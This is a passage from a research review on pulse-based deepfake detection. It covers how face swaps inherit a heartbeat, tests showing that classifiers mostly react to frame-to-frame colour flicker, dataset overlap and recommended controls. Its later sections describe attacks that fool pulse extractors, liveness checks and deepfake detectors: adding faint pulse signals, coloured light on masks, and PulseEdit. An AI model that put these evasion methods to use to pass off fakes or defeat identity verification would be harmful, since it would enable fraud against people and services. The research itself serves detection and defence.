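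| Motion transfer | 12.51 | −4.59 dB | 0.474 |

The face swaps again lost about 2 dB. D'Amelio and colleagues measured almost the same loss with POS, as did Seibold and colleagues for their autoencoder swaps. The three groups defined SNR differently and used different swapping programs, so the close agreement is partly luck, but all three found that the pulse was weakened but still present. The error of 5.70 beats per minute casts doubt on reading an exact heart rate from a swap and suggests that Seibold's studio conditions were unusually favourable.

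Motion transfer degraded the pulse far more. The error of 12.51 beats per minute is no better than guessing a typical resting heart rate. The correlation of 0.474 is weak evidence that the pulse survived, because it was measured after sliding the two waveforms against each other until they matched best. Even two unrelated waveforms will match to some extent if both repeat about once a second.

### Why a face swap keeps the pulse

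A face-swapping network can copy the pulse of the person in the driving video into the fake along with the lighting. It has to reproduce the lighting, because the new face would look pasted on if it stayed bright when a cloud dimmed the room. The network isn't trained either to preserve the pulse or to remove it.

A pulse can be measurable even when the generator copies it poorly. In the earlier example, the pulse was 0.3 brightness levels and the noise after averaging was 0.02 levels. If the network passes on only a third of the pulse, 0.1 levels remain, which is still five times the noise. A real generator also adds errors, so the margin is smaller in practice. But a weakened pulse still gives the correct heart rate as long as no other peak in the spectrum exceeds it. When another peak does, the measured rate jumps, which may be why heart rates extracted from the autoencoder swaps fluctuated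 more than those from the originals.

Seibold's recording with the background disturbance near 150 beats per minute shows this weakening. The person's heart rate was 59. The pulse was twice as strong as the disturbance in the original face but only about as strong in the fake, so an extractor that didn't subtract the background could easily have mistaken the disturbance for the pulse.

Some of the pulse may have bypassed the network. A face swap replaces only part of the head, and the method behind the 858 swaps shrinks the replaced area slightly to hide the seam. This probably leaves a border of the driver's own skin, which Seibold's extractor would pick up because it averages over the whole face. D'Amelio and colleagues avoided most of this problem by measuring patches around the cheeks, which usually lie inside the replaced area. They still found a remnant of the pulse, so untouched skin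 is unlikely to be the full explanation. Neither group tested this directly by removing the pulse from a driver video, making the swap again and checking whether the heartbeat disappeared.

Research on training data for extractors helps to separate the effect of colour from that of movement. To get more videos of moving heads with a known pulse, Paruchuri, Liu and colleagues (*Motion Matters*, 2023) transferred head movements from unrelated videos to recordings of people who had sat still with a sensor. The generator made each new frame from the corresponding frame of the recording and the pose in the unrelated video. In the examples they examined, the strongest frequency in the result was still the heart rate of the person whose skin appeared in it, not of the person who supplied the movement.

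They then trained an extractor on the altered videos, using the original sensor readings as the correct answers. Its error on a separate dataset fell from 4.55 to 0.96 beats per minute. If motion transfer had erased the pulse or replaced it with the driver's, the readings would not have matched the videos, and training on them should have made the extractor worse. The pulse evidently comes from whichever footage supplies the skin colour. In a face swap, the driver video supplies both colour and movement, so the fake has the driver's pulse.

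Paruchuri and colleagues expected no pulse in an animated photograph and no useful pulse in a face swap. Their expectation about photographs makes sense, but later measurements contradict what they expected of face swaps, at least for good footage.

It is less clear why Yang and colleagues found so little of the pulse after motion transfer, since they adapted the same method. Paruchuri and colleagues started from uncompressed video and checked only whether the pulse's main frequency survived, not the rest of the waveform. Almost 80% of Yang's motion transfers came from a different collection, recorded at 20 frames per second, and the two groups used different pulse extractors. The added head movements also make any pulse harder to measure. Any of these differences could have contributed, but nobody has tested them separately.

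How much of the pulse survives also depends on the generator. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods for hiding a person's identity in images and video. They applied each method to 60 recordings of 10 people and scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the pulse's waveform and rate matched those in the original recordings. Of the seven methods that use a generative network, four scored below 0.33, including CIAGAN, which replaces the whole face and scored 0.25. Only two of the seven scored above 0.9, and they barely changed the person's identity. One adds make-up around the eyes, and the other was designed to preserve the heart rate. Wei and colleagues found nearly the same ranking on a second dataset, where they checked the results against a contact sensor.

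These privacy tools show that a generator can produce a convincing face from real footage and still lose most of the heartbeat. Because they aren't deepfake programs, their scores don't measure how often ordinary face swaps keep a pulse. The face swaps that researchers have measured commonly inherit one, but starting from real footage doesn't guarantee it.

### Whether an inherited pulse fools a detector

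Seibold's study received wide press coverage in 2025, some of it wrong. PetaPixel's *Scientists Say Deepfakes Can Take on Human Heartbeats* (2025) added in its headline that this made deepfakes "impossible to detect", and Popular Science's *Scientists warn deepfakes are about to become undetectable* made a similar prediction. Both articles reported that pulse-based detectors had mistaken the fakes for real videos, but the study contains no such result.

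The mistake may have started with the journal's news release, *Deepfakes now come with a realistic heartbeat, making them harder to unmask* (Dijkstra, 2025), which called the researchers' program a "deepfake detector". The program extracts a pulse signal but does not classify videos as real or fake. Seibold and colleagues did not run FakeCatcher, DeepFakesON-Phys or any other published pulse-based detector on their fakes. They trained an experimental classifier on maps of local blood flow, and it reached an AUC of 0.874 on some of the same videos, so the fakes were detectable.

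PetaPixel also wrote that a pulse "can now be faked", which suggests that generators have learned to create one. Both articles correctly explain further down that the heartbeat came from the original footage. Fraunhofer HHI's *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (2025), a press release from the researchers' institute, said that the heart-rate patterns "matched exactly", although the median correlation for the 858 autoencoder swaps was 0.55. BBC Science Focus warned that the finding could make detectors that analyse blood flow across the face "essentially useless". However, the paper recommends developing that kind of detector, because it found the weakness in methods that measure a single heart rate for the whole face.

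A program that accepts any video with a plausible heart rate would probably accept most of the studio swaps. The published detectors are more complicated, and Yang and colleagues came closest to testing one. They trained a classifier on the internal signals of PhysFormer, a neural network that measures pulse, and tested it on people who were not in the training videos. It reached an AUC of 0.893 on face swaps and 0.953 on motion transfers. A classifier that used only head movement, gaze and facial expression did little better than guessing on the swaps (AUC 0.512), which is unsurprising because a swap copies all three from a real person.

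A pulse-based detector can therefore detect many face swaps that carry a pulse. It probably relies on more than the pulse being weaker. When Yang and colleagues classified the videos solely by how far the extracted waveform differed from the sensor's, the AUC on face swaps was only 0.655, even though this method used the true pulse, which a detector in use would not have. The classifier did much better without it, perhaps because PhysFormer's internal signals also contain traces of the swapping program. Those traces would also have been in the training data, because the same two programs made the swaps for both training and testing.

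## Intervention tests: what the detectors respond to

A pulse-based detector can score well without using the heartbeat. To find out what it uses, researchers can change one property of the input at a time and see whether its verdicts change. Harraq and Aldwairi did this in *Pulse or Provenance?* (November 2026), using classifiers built like those in pulse-based detectors. The classifiers responded mainly to flicker, or small colour changes between frames. In talking-face videos, they worked as well on the background as on the face. They also learned to recognize which collection a real video came from.

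Seibold and colleagues had similarly warned in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* that pulse-based detectors might be relying on background artifacts or noise.

### Treating real and fake videos alike

Harraq and Aldwairi first corrected the uneven sampling of real and fake videos in their PulseGuard study. In the new study, every video contributes one window, its first 160 frames. They left out shorter videos instead of stretching them, which removed 43% of the talking faces but almost no real videos. To compare frequencies in talking faces, they also converted the real videos from 30 to 25 frames per second, the rate of most of these fakes, and re-encoded both groups the same way.

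With this matched sampling, a CHROM signal from the face gave an AUC of 0.694 on FaceForensics++. The AUC rose to 0.901 when the researchers took real windows from the whole video but fake windows only from the start. The rise remained when they kept the amount of training data the same, so it came from comparing later parts of real videos with the opening seconds of fakes.

The other collection Harraq and Aldwairi used was *Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which combines the real videos of Celeb-DF with 53,196 fakes from 22 generators, covering face swaps, reenactment and talking faces. They assigned 41 of the 59 celebrities to training, nine to validation and nine to testing, and used a swap only if both of its celebrities were in the same group. This left about 100 real test videos of nine people, a small sample for judging how a detector would perform on videos of the general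 public.

For each frame, they averaged the red, green and blue values over the face, a background area and the whole picture. The face box stayed fixed throughout each video, so a jittery face tracker could not cause flicker. From these averages they calculated green-channel, CHROM and POS traces, each with one value per frame. They also ran RhythmFormer on the face. They then trained a small neural network to classify each kind of trace as real or fake.

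### The background works as well as the face

The table shows the AUC for several traces and types of fake. The last three columns use only the face.

| Fakes | Trace | Face | Background | Whole picture | Pulse band only | 4–12 Hz only | Frames shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking faces | CHROM | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.943 | 0.992 | 0.521 |
| Talking faces | Green channel | 0.931 | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.802 | 0.911 | 0.604 |
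| Talking faces | RhythmFormer | 0.869 | – | – | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.679 |
| Reenactment | CHROM | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 0.996 | 0.505 |
| Face swaps in Celeb-DF++ | CHROM | 0.888 | 0.720 | 0.860 | 0.547 | 0.798 | 0.496 |
| FaceForensics++ | CHROM | 0.694 | 0.537 | 0.623 | 0.500 | 0.637 | 0.504 |

The background separated real videos from generated talking faces as well as the skin did, even though a wall or a curtain has no blood flow. Part of that separation may come from movement unrelated to the heartbeat. A talking face made from a photograph often has a frozen background, while a real camera shakes a little and things move behind the speaker.

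The ranking of the extractors is also evidence against a heartbeat signal. RhythmFormer is the most specialized pulse extractor of the three, but its trace was the least useful for detection. If the useful information were a pulse, a better pulse measurement should have helped. CHROM keeps much more of the colour variation that RhythmFormer is trained to ignore.

The near-perfect CHROM scores came from classifiers that had trained on fakes from the same generators they were tested on. Li and colleagues tested eight general detectors trained only on the face swaps of the original Celeb-DF. The detectors' average AUC on talking faces was between 0.46 and 0.75, depending on the generator.

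Harraq and Aldwairi had found IP-LAP the hardest generator to detect with PulseGuard. In these tests its fakes were still hard to detect with RhythmFormer (AUC 0.711), but CHROM reached 0.990 on the face and 0.993 on the background, so the low scores reflected the choice of extractor. Another possible explanation was that IP-LAP fakes keep real footage of the upper face and so contain a real pulse. The background result counts against this, because backgrounds were much less informative in swaps, which do keep real footage. Li and colleagues also describe making all their talking faces from the first frame of a real video, which counts against it too.

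### Faster than a heartbeat

Shuffling the frames of a window, which keeps every colour value but destroys their order, reduced the AUC for CHROM on talking faces to 0.521, close to chance. Static colour statistics of the same windows didn't separate real from fake either, so the classifier must be using how colour changes over time.

Harraq and Aldwairi then split the traces by frequency. On talking faces, the range from 4 to 12 Hz, which is faster than any heart rate, gave an AUC of 0.992, against 0.943 for the pulse band. It was also more useful than the pulse band on reenactment, face swaps and FaceForensics++. This range contained 17.1% of the trace's power in talking faces and 12.1% in real videos. For reenactment the difference was much larger, 19.4% against 6.3%. Over a whole window, a fake's colour varied less than a real video's, but it changed more abruptly between neighbouring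 frames.

An AUC of 0.943 is still high, so the pulse band is useful, but flicker and head movements can also extend into it. The researchers programmed a second version of the experiment from scratch, with a simpler classifier. In that version, the pulse band gave an AUC of 0.802 on the face and 0.698 on the background, so it is more informative on the face. The reason could equally be a heartbeat or the way a talking head moves.

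Ciftci and colleagues got a similar result years earlier in their FakeCatcher study, when they repeated their test on pairs of real and fake videos using only certain frequencies. Guessing on these pairs would be right half the time.

| Frequencies used | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| All (0–15 Hz) | 95.15% |
| Below 1.05 Hz | 80.58% |
| 1.05–3.04 Hz | 88.51% |
| 3.04–4.68 Hz | 88.21% |
| Above 4.68 Hz | 94.92% |

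With 1,320 segments, the difference between using all frequencies and using only those above 4.68 Hz is about three segments. Ciftci and colleagues nevertheless concluded that generators leave their noise in "no clear frequency interval" and kept the whole range. The same data held another hint, since simple statistics of the signals, such as the mean and the spread, identified the real video in 65% of pairs, but in 75.69% when applied to the change between consecutive frames.

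This comparison between bands isn't entirely fair, because the highest band is about five times as wide as the one from 1.05 to 3.04 Hz. The highest band may also contain a little of the heartbeat, since a pulse of 1.2 Hz has weaker overtones at 2.4, 3.6 and 4.8 Hz. FakeCatcher's frequency test therefore doesn't by itself rule out that the detector responds to a heartbeat. The background test in *Pulse or Provenance?* is much stronger evidence against a heartbeat as the main explanation, at least for fakes made from a single image.

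D'Amelio and colleagues found that frequencies outside the pulse band were more useful in uncompressed video but generally less useful after heavy compression. In the tests by Harraq and Aldwairi, strong compression reduced the AUC of CHROM on talking faces to 0.857, and retraining on compressed videos raised it to 0.931. Some of what the classifier had learned to use, whether flicker or something else, therefore survives compression.

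Differences in file format could have produced all these results, since the original real and fake files differ in frame rate, resolution, codec and sound. Harraq and Aldwairi equalized the formats step by step, and the AUC for CHROM never fell below 0.986. Earlier, when they gave all videos the same frame rate, PulseGuard's AUC rose slightly, from 0.822 to 0.846. However, re-encoding cannot remove every effect of what happened to a video before it entered the dataset, and they accept that the recording and processing history of the real videos contributes to the differences.

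### Changing one thing in a trace

The tests so far show where useful information is available. To find out which information a trained classifier relies on, the researchers left the CHROM classifier unchanged and altered the traces of test videos. On unaltered traces, it misjudged 2.0% of real videos and 2.0% of talking faces.

| Change to the trace | Wrong verdicts afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fakes: fastest fluctuations smoothed away | 97% pass as real |
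| Fakes: stronger smoothing | 85% pass as real |
| Fakes: only frame-to-frame alternation removed | 75% pass as real |
| Fakes: 4–12 Hz removed | 1.6% pass as real |
| Fakes: synthetic pulse added | 2.5% pass as real |
| Fakes: pulse band removed | 2.2% pass as real |
| Real videos: alternation raised to the level of fakes | 99.8% flagged as fake |
| Real videos: pulse band removed | 3.7% flagged as fake |
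| Real videos: two equally wide, faster bands removed | 9.0% and 15.7% flagged as fake |

The classifier responds mainly to colour alternation between consecutive frames. At 25 frames per second, a colour that rises in one frame and falls in the next completes 12.5 cycles per second, which is the Nyquist limit. Talking faces had 26% of their trace power just below that limit, compared with 1.4% for real videos. Adding alternation to real traces made the classifier reject nearly all of them.

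This also explains why removing 4 to 12 Hz from the fakes had no effect. The alternation is slightly faster than 12 Hz, so it remained in the trace. A new classifier trained on 4 to 12 Hz alone reached 0.992, so that range also contains enough information, but a classifier with access to everything relied on the strongest clue. Stronger smoothing gave an odd result for a similar reason. It left the fakes smoother than real videos on average, and the classifier treated some of them as abnormal.

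The synthetic pulse was a regular wave at a normal heart rate, about as strong as the pulse band in real traces. It increased the share of fakes that passed from 2.0% to only 2.5%, and doubling its power increased the share to 6.2%. Removing the pulse band from real videos affected the classifier less than removing other bands of the same width, so the classifier was not especially sensitive to heart-rate frequencies.

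This makes an attacker's task much easier than the designers of pulse-based detectors intended. The presence or absence of a pulse has little effect on the classifier's output, provided that colour changes smoothly between frames. A generator trained against the classifier would learn to reduce flicker and could succeed without ever producing a heartbeat. A defender could then retrain the classifier on the new fakes, but it would again learn whatever most easily separated real videos from fake ones.

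Harraq and Aldwairi altered the extracted traces, though, not the videos, so the 97% is not a success rate for evading a detector. A trace is easy to smooth because it has only one number per frame. Producing a whole video that gives a smooth trace is harder, and later compression may add new fluctuations.

The classifier trained on RhythmFormer's traces wrongly flagged 13.7% of real videos when the pulse band was removed, compared with 5.1% and 1.4% when each of the other two bands was removed. It depended more on the pulse band than the other classifiers did, as one would expect given that RhythmFormer was trained to measure pulse. It was also the least accurate classifier and detected the fewest fakes, with an AUC of 0.509 on face swaps.

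### Where the flicker comes from

To check whether generators add the flicker, Harraq and Aldwairi made fakes of 199 real Celeb-DF videos, using each video to drive its own fake. Each fake therefore had the same person, scene and movement as its original, and they gave both the same final encoding. They used two reenactment generators, LivePortrait and the Thin-Plate Spline Motion Model (TPSMM), which can both animate the first frame of a video with the movements from the rest. LivePortrait can also rebuild each frame from itself, which passes the video through the same network without animating a still image.

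| Generator | How it made the fake | AUC against the originals | 95% interval | Power at 4–12 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LivePortrait | First frame animated, face pasted into it | 0.830 | 0.744–0.902 | 16.7% |
| LivePortrait | First frame animated, whole face crop generated | 0.931 | 0.878–0.971 | 17.8% |
| TPSMM | First frame animated, face pasted into it | 0.767 | 0.656–0.865 | 12.4% |
| TPSMM | First frame animated, whole face crop generated | 0.896 | 0.835–0.944 | 14.3% |
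| LivePortrait | Each frame rebuilt from itself | 0.582 | 0.465–0.707 | 10.2% |

In the original videos, about 10% of the power lay between 4 and 12 Hz. Animating a single frame increased that share, while rebuilding each frame from itself left it almost unchanged. The network's rendering and the pasting of the face therefore can't explain the flicker on their own. The intervals are wide because each test had only 32 to 34 videos of each kind. TPSMM has no mode for rebuilding single frames. The alternation near the Nyquist limit was much weaker than in the talking faces of Celeb-DF++, at most 11.3% of the power compared with 26%. Some of that 26% may come from how the makers of the talking faces saved the videos.

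Harraq and Aldwairi hypothesize that the generator renders every frame from the same still image plus a predicted movement, and that nothing keeps the small colour errors consistent from one frame to the next. This doesn't explain why separately rebuilt frames don't flicker too. Neighbouring frames of a real video are almost identical, so the network probably makes almost the same error in each, whereas predicted movements may change more abruptly.

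Work on video quality supports the general idea. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026) describes flicker in a network that compresses and reconstructs video. The network is trained by comparing each frame with the original separately, so it isn't penalized for inconsistency over time. *FluentAvatar* (2025) gives another cause of flicker in diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Neighbouring frames start from different noise, so the steps proceed slightly differently for each one. The flicker persists in EchoMimic even though it links frames to one another. LivePortrait and TPSMM don't start from random noise, so differences in starting noise can't be the only cause.

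Developers have good reason to remove flicker even if no one is checking for deepfakes, because viewers dislike it. *ConsistTalk* (2025) presents a talking-face generator designed to suppress flicker. *MirrorMe* (2025) compares two consecutive frames from a newer generator with two from EchoMimicV2 and finds that the newer generator's background is nearly static, while EchoMimicV2's is very noisy. Ordinary improvements in quality could therefore make a detector that relies on flicker obsolete.

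This may already have happened with some fakes. In *Celeb-DF*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) smoothed the positions of facial points over time to reduce visible flicker in their face swaps. In Harraq and Aldwairi's tests, CHROM separated these swaps from real videos with an AUC of only 0.604, compared with 1.000 for swaps made with SimSwap. The smoothing is a plausible reason for the difference, but the original Celeb-DF swaps differ from the others in many ways, and the tests didn't compare versions with and without smoothing.

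### Recognizing the collection a video came from

A detector that has learned what distinguishes fakes should classify real videos as real, whatever their source. To test this, Harraq and Aldwairi ran classifiers trained on Celeb-DF++ on real videos from elsewhere. For comparison, they also tested CLIP, a general-purpose image network that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, with a small classifier added. The first column of results is for real YouTube videos collected the same way as Celeb-DF's own.

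| Fakes used in training | Classifier | Real YouTube videos flagged as fake | Real FaceForensics++ videos flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking faces | CHROM, face | 1% | 99.1% |
| Talking faces | CHROM, background | 3% | 77.8% |
| Talking faces | CLIP | 38% | 86.0% |
| All 22 generators | CHROM, face | 18% | 99.7% |
| All 22 generators | CLIP | 47% | 87.8% |

The CHROM classifier had in effect learned to label a video fake unless it resembled the real videos in Celeb-DF. This may be because the colour traces of real FaceForensics++ videos have more of their power between 4 and 12 Hz (13.4%) than those of Celeb-DF++ face swaps (8.4%) or the real videos the researchers compared with those swaps (6.3%). A threshold that works within Celeb-DF++ can therefore easily misclassify real videos from another source as fake.

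A CHROM classifier trained to tell real Celeb-DF videos from real FaceForensics++ videos reached an AUC of 1.000. With randomly assigned labels, its AUC stayed near 0.5, so it could not separate just any two groups of videos. A high AUC within one dataset may therefore partly reflect differences in how its real and fake videos were recorded, saved and shared.

CLIP shows that this weakness is not limited to pulse signals, and studies of detectors for other AI-generated video have found it too. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) set each detector to flag 5% of the real clips from its own benchmark. Every type of detector then flagged at least 15% of the real clips in at least one other public collection. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) reports that camera effects such as autofocus hunting and sensor noise also cause false alarms in detectors that analyse changes between frames. One such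 detector, D3, had a false-alarm rate 39 percentage points higher when those effects were present.

Pulse signals might still help a general detector, but the evidence so far is discouraging. On all 22 generators, Harraq and Aldwairi measured an AUC of 0.957 for CLIP alone, which fell to 0.938 when they added RhythmFormer's waveform and the mouth patterns from their September study.

### When test videos appear in training

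A dataset can also inflate scores if its training and test videos overlap. Li and colleagues split Celeb-DF++ by video rather than by person. Harraq and Aldwairi found that every fake in the test set shows someone who also appears in the training data, and that 85% of the talking-face fakes in the test set were made from a real video in the training set. The original Celeb-DF has similar overlaps. Ciftci and colleagues state that FakeCatcher's 91.50% accuracy on Celeb-DF comes from the official split, but nobody has measured how the overlap affected it.

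Overlap between training and test videos can make a detector look better or worse. When Harraq and Aldwairi removed training fakes that showed the same pair of celebrities as a test fake, CLIP's AUC was 0.759, compared with 0.819 when they removed the same number of fakes at random. But removing the real training videos from which test fakes were made slightly increased the AUC, presumably because the detector had learned to treat those scenes as real, which made fakes of them harder to catch.

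The largest distortion occurred in tests on a generator left out of training, which are supposed to be especially demanding. The researchers left out each generator in turn and varied how much else the training and test sets had in common. The weaker detector in the table, which Harraq and Aldwairi had introduced in September, combines the pulse waveform with mouth patterns.

| What training and test sets share | Waveform and mouth patterns | CLIP |
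|---|---|---|
| People and real test videos | 0.929 | 0.994 |
| People only | 0.600 | 0.971 |
| Neither | 0.634 | 0.947 |

When its training data included the real test videos, the weaker detector could recognize them individually and treat everything else as fake. It would then appear to perform excellently on an unfamiliar generator despite having learned very little about fakes. Removing those videos accounts for most of the fall in AUC from 0.929 to 0.634, because the AUC was already down to 0.600 while the training and test sets still shared people. CLIP's AUC fell much less, so this kind of overlap can make a weak detector look almost as good as a strong one.

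PulseGuard's published scores don't have this problem, because Harraq and Aldwairi kept the celebrities apart from the start, but the scores do reflect the uneven sampling that the November study corrected.

### How far the results apply, and what to test next

The classifiers in Harraq and Aldwairi's experiments share the basic design of published pulse-based detectors but are not the same systems. FakeCatcher compares many regions of the face, and DeepRhythm amplifies colour changes and weights parts of the face, so either might use information that a single averaged trace doesn't contain. The only published system the researchers ran was DeepFakesON-Phys. It performed close to chance on talking faces, so it evidently did not pick up the clue that made CHROM so accurate. A CHROM classifier trained on talking faces was also close to chance on FaceForensics++, with an AUC of 0.504.

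Nobody measured the pulse of the people in these videos either, so although the experiments can show that a classifier doesn't mainly use a heartbeat, they can't show that the fakes have none. The evidence is strongest for talking faces and reenactment. The flicker was weaker in face swaps, and FaceForensics++ had no excess power between 4 and 12 Hz, so any success classifiers have on that dataset must have another explanation.

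Harraq and Aldwairi recommend that anyone who presents a detector based on physiology should report six controls along with its accuracy:

1. Run the same model on the background and on whole frames, without locating a face.
2. Shuffle the frames and test again.
3. Report results for the pulse band and for other frequencies separately.
4. Select and re-encode real and fake videos in exactly the same way.
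5. Test real videos from other sources, and check whether the model can tell two collections of real videos apart.
6. Keep the people in the training and test sets separate, counting both people in a face swap.

These controls are easy to run because they need only existing videos and no pulse sensor. The background test is probably the most informative for a detector said to respond to blood flow. It works best on fully generated videos. In a face swap, the background is usually real footage, so the detector would be expected to score poorly there whether it uses a pulse or flicker on the face. A detector could pass all six controls and still be easy to fool, because none of them includes a video altered to defeat it.

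## Attack experiments that add a pulse to a face

Several research groups have added a fake pulse to videos of faces. Most edited the pixels of a finished video, and one also shone light on real faces and a mask during filming. Most of these attacks easily misled pulse extractors, but there are far fewer results on deepfake detectors.

Some of this work concerns liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera during identity verification. An impostor can show the camera a photo, a screen or a mask (a presentation attack) or replace the camera's video stream (an injection attack). Light on a mask could help with a presentation attack. Editing the pulse in a video only helps an attacker who can also inject the edited video.

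### Faint noise and coloured light

In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth and colleagues first altered finished videos by adding a regular fluctuation too faint for viewers to notice. When they then measured the pulse with a neural network, the result shifted to their chosen heart rate in 99.9% of cases, and in 92.9% under their tightest limits on the change.

A tiny added signal is enough because the real pulse is just as faint. If a heartbeat changes the skin's green value by 0.3 levels, as in the earlier example, an added fluctuation twice that size would still be invisible but would have four times the heartbeat's power, and so a higher peak in the spectrum.

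*Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* also describes a physical version of the attack. The researchers lit four people's faces, and then a 3D-printed mask, with coloured light that varied at a chosen rate but was hard to notice. They measured the pulse with the network and the two formula-based extractors, CHROM and POS.

| Extractor | Success on live faces | Success on the mask |
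|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 29.8% | 100% |
| CHROM | 5.9% | 75.0% |
| POS | 93.0% | 99.2% |

The two columns use different definitions of success. On a live face, the attack succeeded if the reading was closer to the target than to the person's true heart rate. If the true rate was 70 and the target 120, any reading above 95 counted. The mask has no true heart rate, so the reading had to be within 2 beats per minute of the target. The attack did better on the mask even though this definition was stricter.

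Adding a pulse with light is easier on the mask than on a live face, where the added signal has to be stronger than the person's own pulse. Even a weak remnant of the light can be the highest peak in the mask's spectrum, and an extractor will output that peak as a heart rate, just as it outputs a heart rate for a wall.

CHROM and POS respond differently to coloured light, which probably explains much of the gap between them on live faces. Both are designed to cancel changes in lighting, but they mainly cancel changes in brightness, and coloured light affects the three colour channels unequally. CHROM subtracts one colour mixture from another, which removes the light's effect if both mixtures rise together but strengthens it if one rises while the other falls. POS uses different mixtures, so it can amplify a light that CHROM cancels. CHROM's 5.9% may therefore not hold for light of another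 colour.

One of the four target rates was 300 beats per minute, which is outside the pulse band. CHROM would score 75.0% on the mask if it followed the other three targets every time and never followed this one, perhaps because a filter removed the 300-beat signal. The attack on CHROM may therefore have succeeded more than 75.0% of the time at plausible heart rates.

Speth and colleagues showed that a camera can measure a chosen heart rate on a plastic mask. They did not test a complete liveness classifier, but the attack would defeat a check that accepts any face with a plausible heart rate. The mask's signal was weaker than a live person's, so a check that also required a normal signal strength might reject it. An attacker could respond with stronger light, but someone might notice it.

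Such a check would need to measure signal strength before a neural network cleans up the signal. *Hallucinated Heartbeats* (Speth, Vance and colleagues, 2023) found that pulse networks trained only on live people "hallucinate" a realistic waveform when the video is very noisy or contains no live person. The mask results can't be hallucinations alone, because the readings matched the targets, but a well-shaped waveform from such a network is poor evidence of blood flow.

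More recent work simulates the lighting instead of changing it in the room. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Lighting is Unreliable*, estimate the light in an existing video, predict a subtle change that will mislead heart-rate measurement, and render the video again under the new light. The altered videos misled 11 heart-rate methods. Like the experiment with light on the mask, this one tested heart-rate extractors, so how a real-or-fake classifier would respond is still unknown.

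### PulseEdit: choosing the smallest useful change

The best evidence on detectors comes from *PulseEdit* (Chen, Liao and Wu, 2022), which describes a program that removes the pulse from a video of a face or replaces it with another. The developers intended the program to protect privacy, because anyone with such a video can try to measure the person's heart rate, for example to judge how nervous a negotiator is.

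PulseEdit first measures how the skin colour varies over time in many overlapping patches of the face. It then looks for a change over time in red, green and blue that, when added to all the patches, makes their signals resemble a chosen target pulse. In simplified form, it maximizes

(average correlation with the target) − λ × (average squared size of the change)

The correlation is 1 if the edited signal and the target rise and fall exactly together. The second term penalizes the size of the change, and λ sets its weight. A high λ makes the edit harder to see but leaves more of the original pulse.

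The result is usually a change of less than one brightness level, which a video file can't store in a single pixel. PulseEdit solves this by changing pixels at random. To raise the average by 0.3 levels, it gives each skin pixel a 30% chance of being raised by one level. The average over thousands of pixels then matches the intended colour. Averaging over many pixels is also what allows a camera to record a pulse smaller than one level.

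Chen and colleagues tested the program on 60 recordings of 10 people who sat still, talked or moved their heads. They tried to make every video show a heart rate of 120 beats per minute and checked the result with five extractors, two of them neural networks. With a strong enough edit, the readings were within 1 beat per minute of the target in uncompressed video and within 10 after compression. The edit also worked when they measured the forehead and each cheek separately.

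Whether people could see the edit depended on its strength. In a survey with 28 responses, viewers saw the original and edited versions of a video and tried to pick the original. The share of correct answers dropped abruptly at a medium strength, which Chen and colleagues then used in their main tests.

A beating heart also makes the head move slightly, and some programs measure heart rate from that movement. PulseEdit changes only colour, so a detector could in principle compare the heart rates measured from colour and from movement and flag a mismatch. This may be hard in practice, since the movement method works only for people who sit still. The edit also increased that method's errors, perhaps because changing the pixels disturbs the tracking of points on the face.

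*Visual Content Privacy Protection* (2023), a survey, criticizes PulseEdit as too slow for live video and weak against extractors based on deep learning. The first criticism is fair, since PulseEdit's slowest step handled about 10 frames per second on the researchers' computer. The second is less consistent with the original tests, where PulseEdit misled the two neural networks about as well as the other extractors. Other networks may be harder to mislead.

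According to the survey, a later method, *Privacy-Phys* (Sun and Li, 2022), is faster and more effective. It modifies the pulse with a pre-trained neural network that processes several frames together, and Sun and Li propose it for online meetings as well as uploaded videos. Speed matters in a live call or identity check because the video must be modified as it is sent. Zhou and colleagues also edit the pulse in existing clips, but through a neural network's internal representation of the video.

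### Three detectors before and after the edit

Chen and colleagues tested PulseEdit against two liveness detectors and one deepfake detector. One liveness detector came from *Time Analysis of Pulse-based Face Anti-Spoofing in Visible and NIR*, by Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, which studied pulse detection as a defence against masks and good-quality photos. This detector assesses the quality of the pulse signal. The other, from Liu and colleagues' *3D Mask Face Anti-Spoofing with Remote Photoplethysmography*, checks whether the signals from different parts of the face agree. The deepfake detector was FakeCatcher's neural network.

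For the liveness tests, the researchers used videos of 12 people with and without 3D masks, and edited only the mask videos. For the deepfake test, they trained their own copy of FakeCatcher on an early version of Celeb-DF and edited the fakes in the test set. The equal error rate in the table is a detector's error rate at the threshold where it wrongly flags real faces as often as it misses fakes.

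| Detector | Fakes | AUC before | AUC after | Equal error rate before | Equal error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues | 3D masks | 0.77 | 0.31 | 29% | 40% |
| Liu and colleagues | 3D masks | 0.94 | 0.73 | 10% | 26% |
| FakeCatcher (copy) | Deepfakes | 0.76 | 0.57 | 29% | 47% |

An AUC of 0.31 means that the first detector usually rated an edited mask as more likely to be live than a real face. That is plausible for a detector that judges signal quality, because the added pulse was based on a regular wave and may have been cleaner than a real heartbeat recorded on video. However, the AUC is inconsistent with the 40% equal error rate in the same row. At that error rate, the detector catches 60% of the masks while wrongly flagging 40% of live faces. Lowering the threshold further can only catch more masks, so the AUC must be at least 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The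 edit clearly harmed this detector, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Liu's detector resisted the attack better, which is a little surprising because PulseEdit adds the same fluctuation to the whole face and should make the signals from different parts of the face more similar. The detector still made more than twice as many mistakes as before.

After the attack, Chen and colleagues' copy of FakeCatcher had an AUC of 0.57, but this came from only 38 real and 62 fake videos, too few to distinguish the result from guessing. The copy was also fairly weak before the attack. It was wrong about 29% of the time at the equal-error threshold, whereas Ciftci and colleagues had reported that the original classified 91.50% of Celeb-DF videos correctly. The two groups used different versions of the dataset, and Chen and colleagues had only 1,103 training videos, so the copy's results may not show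 how a well-trained FakeCatcher would have performed under the attack.

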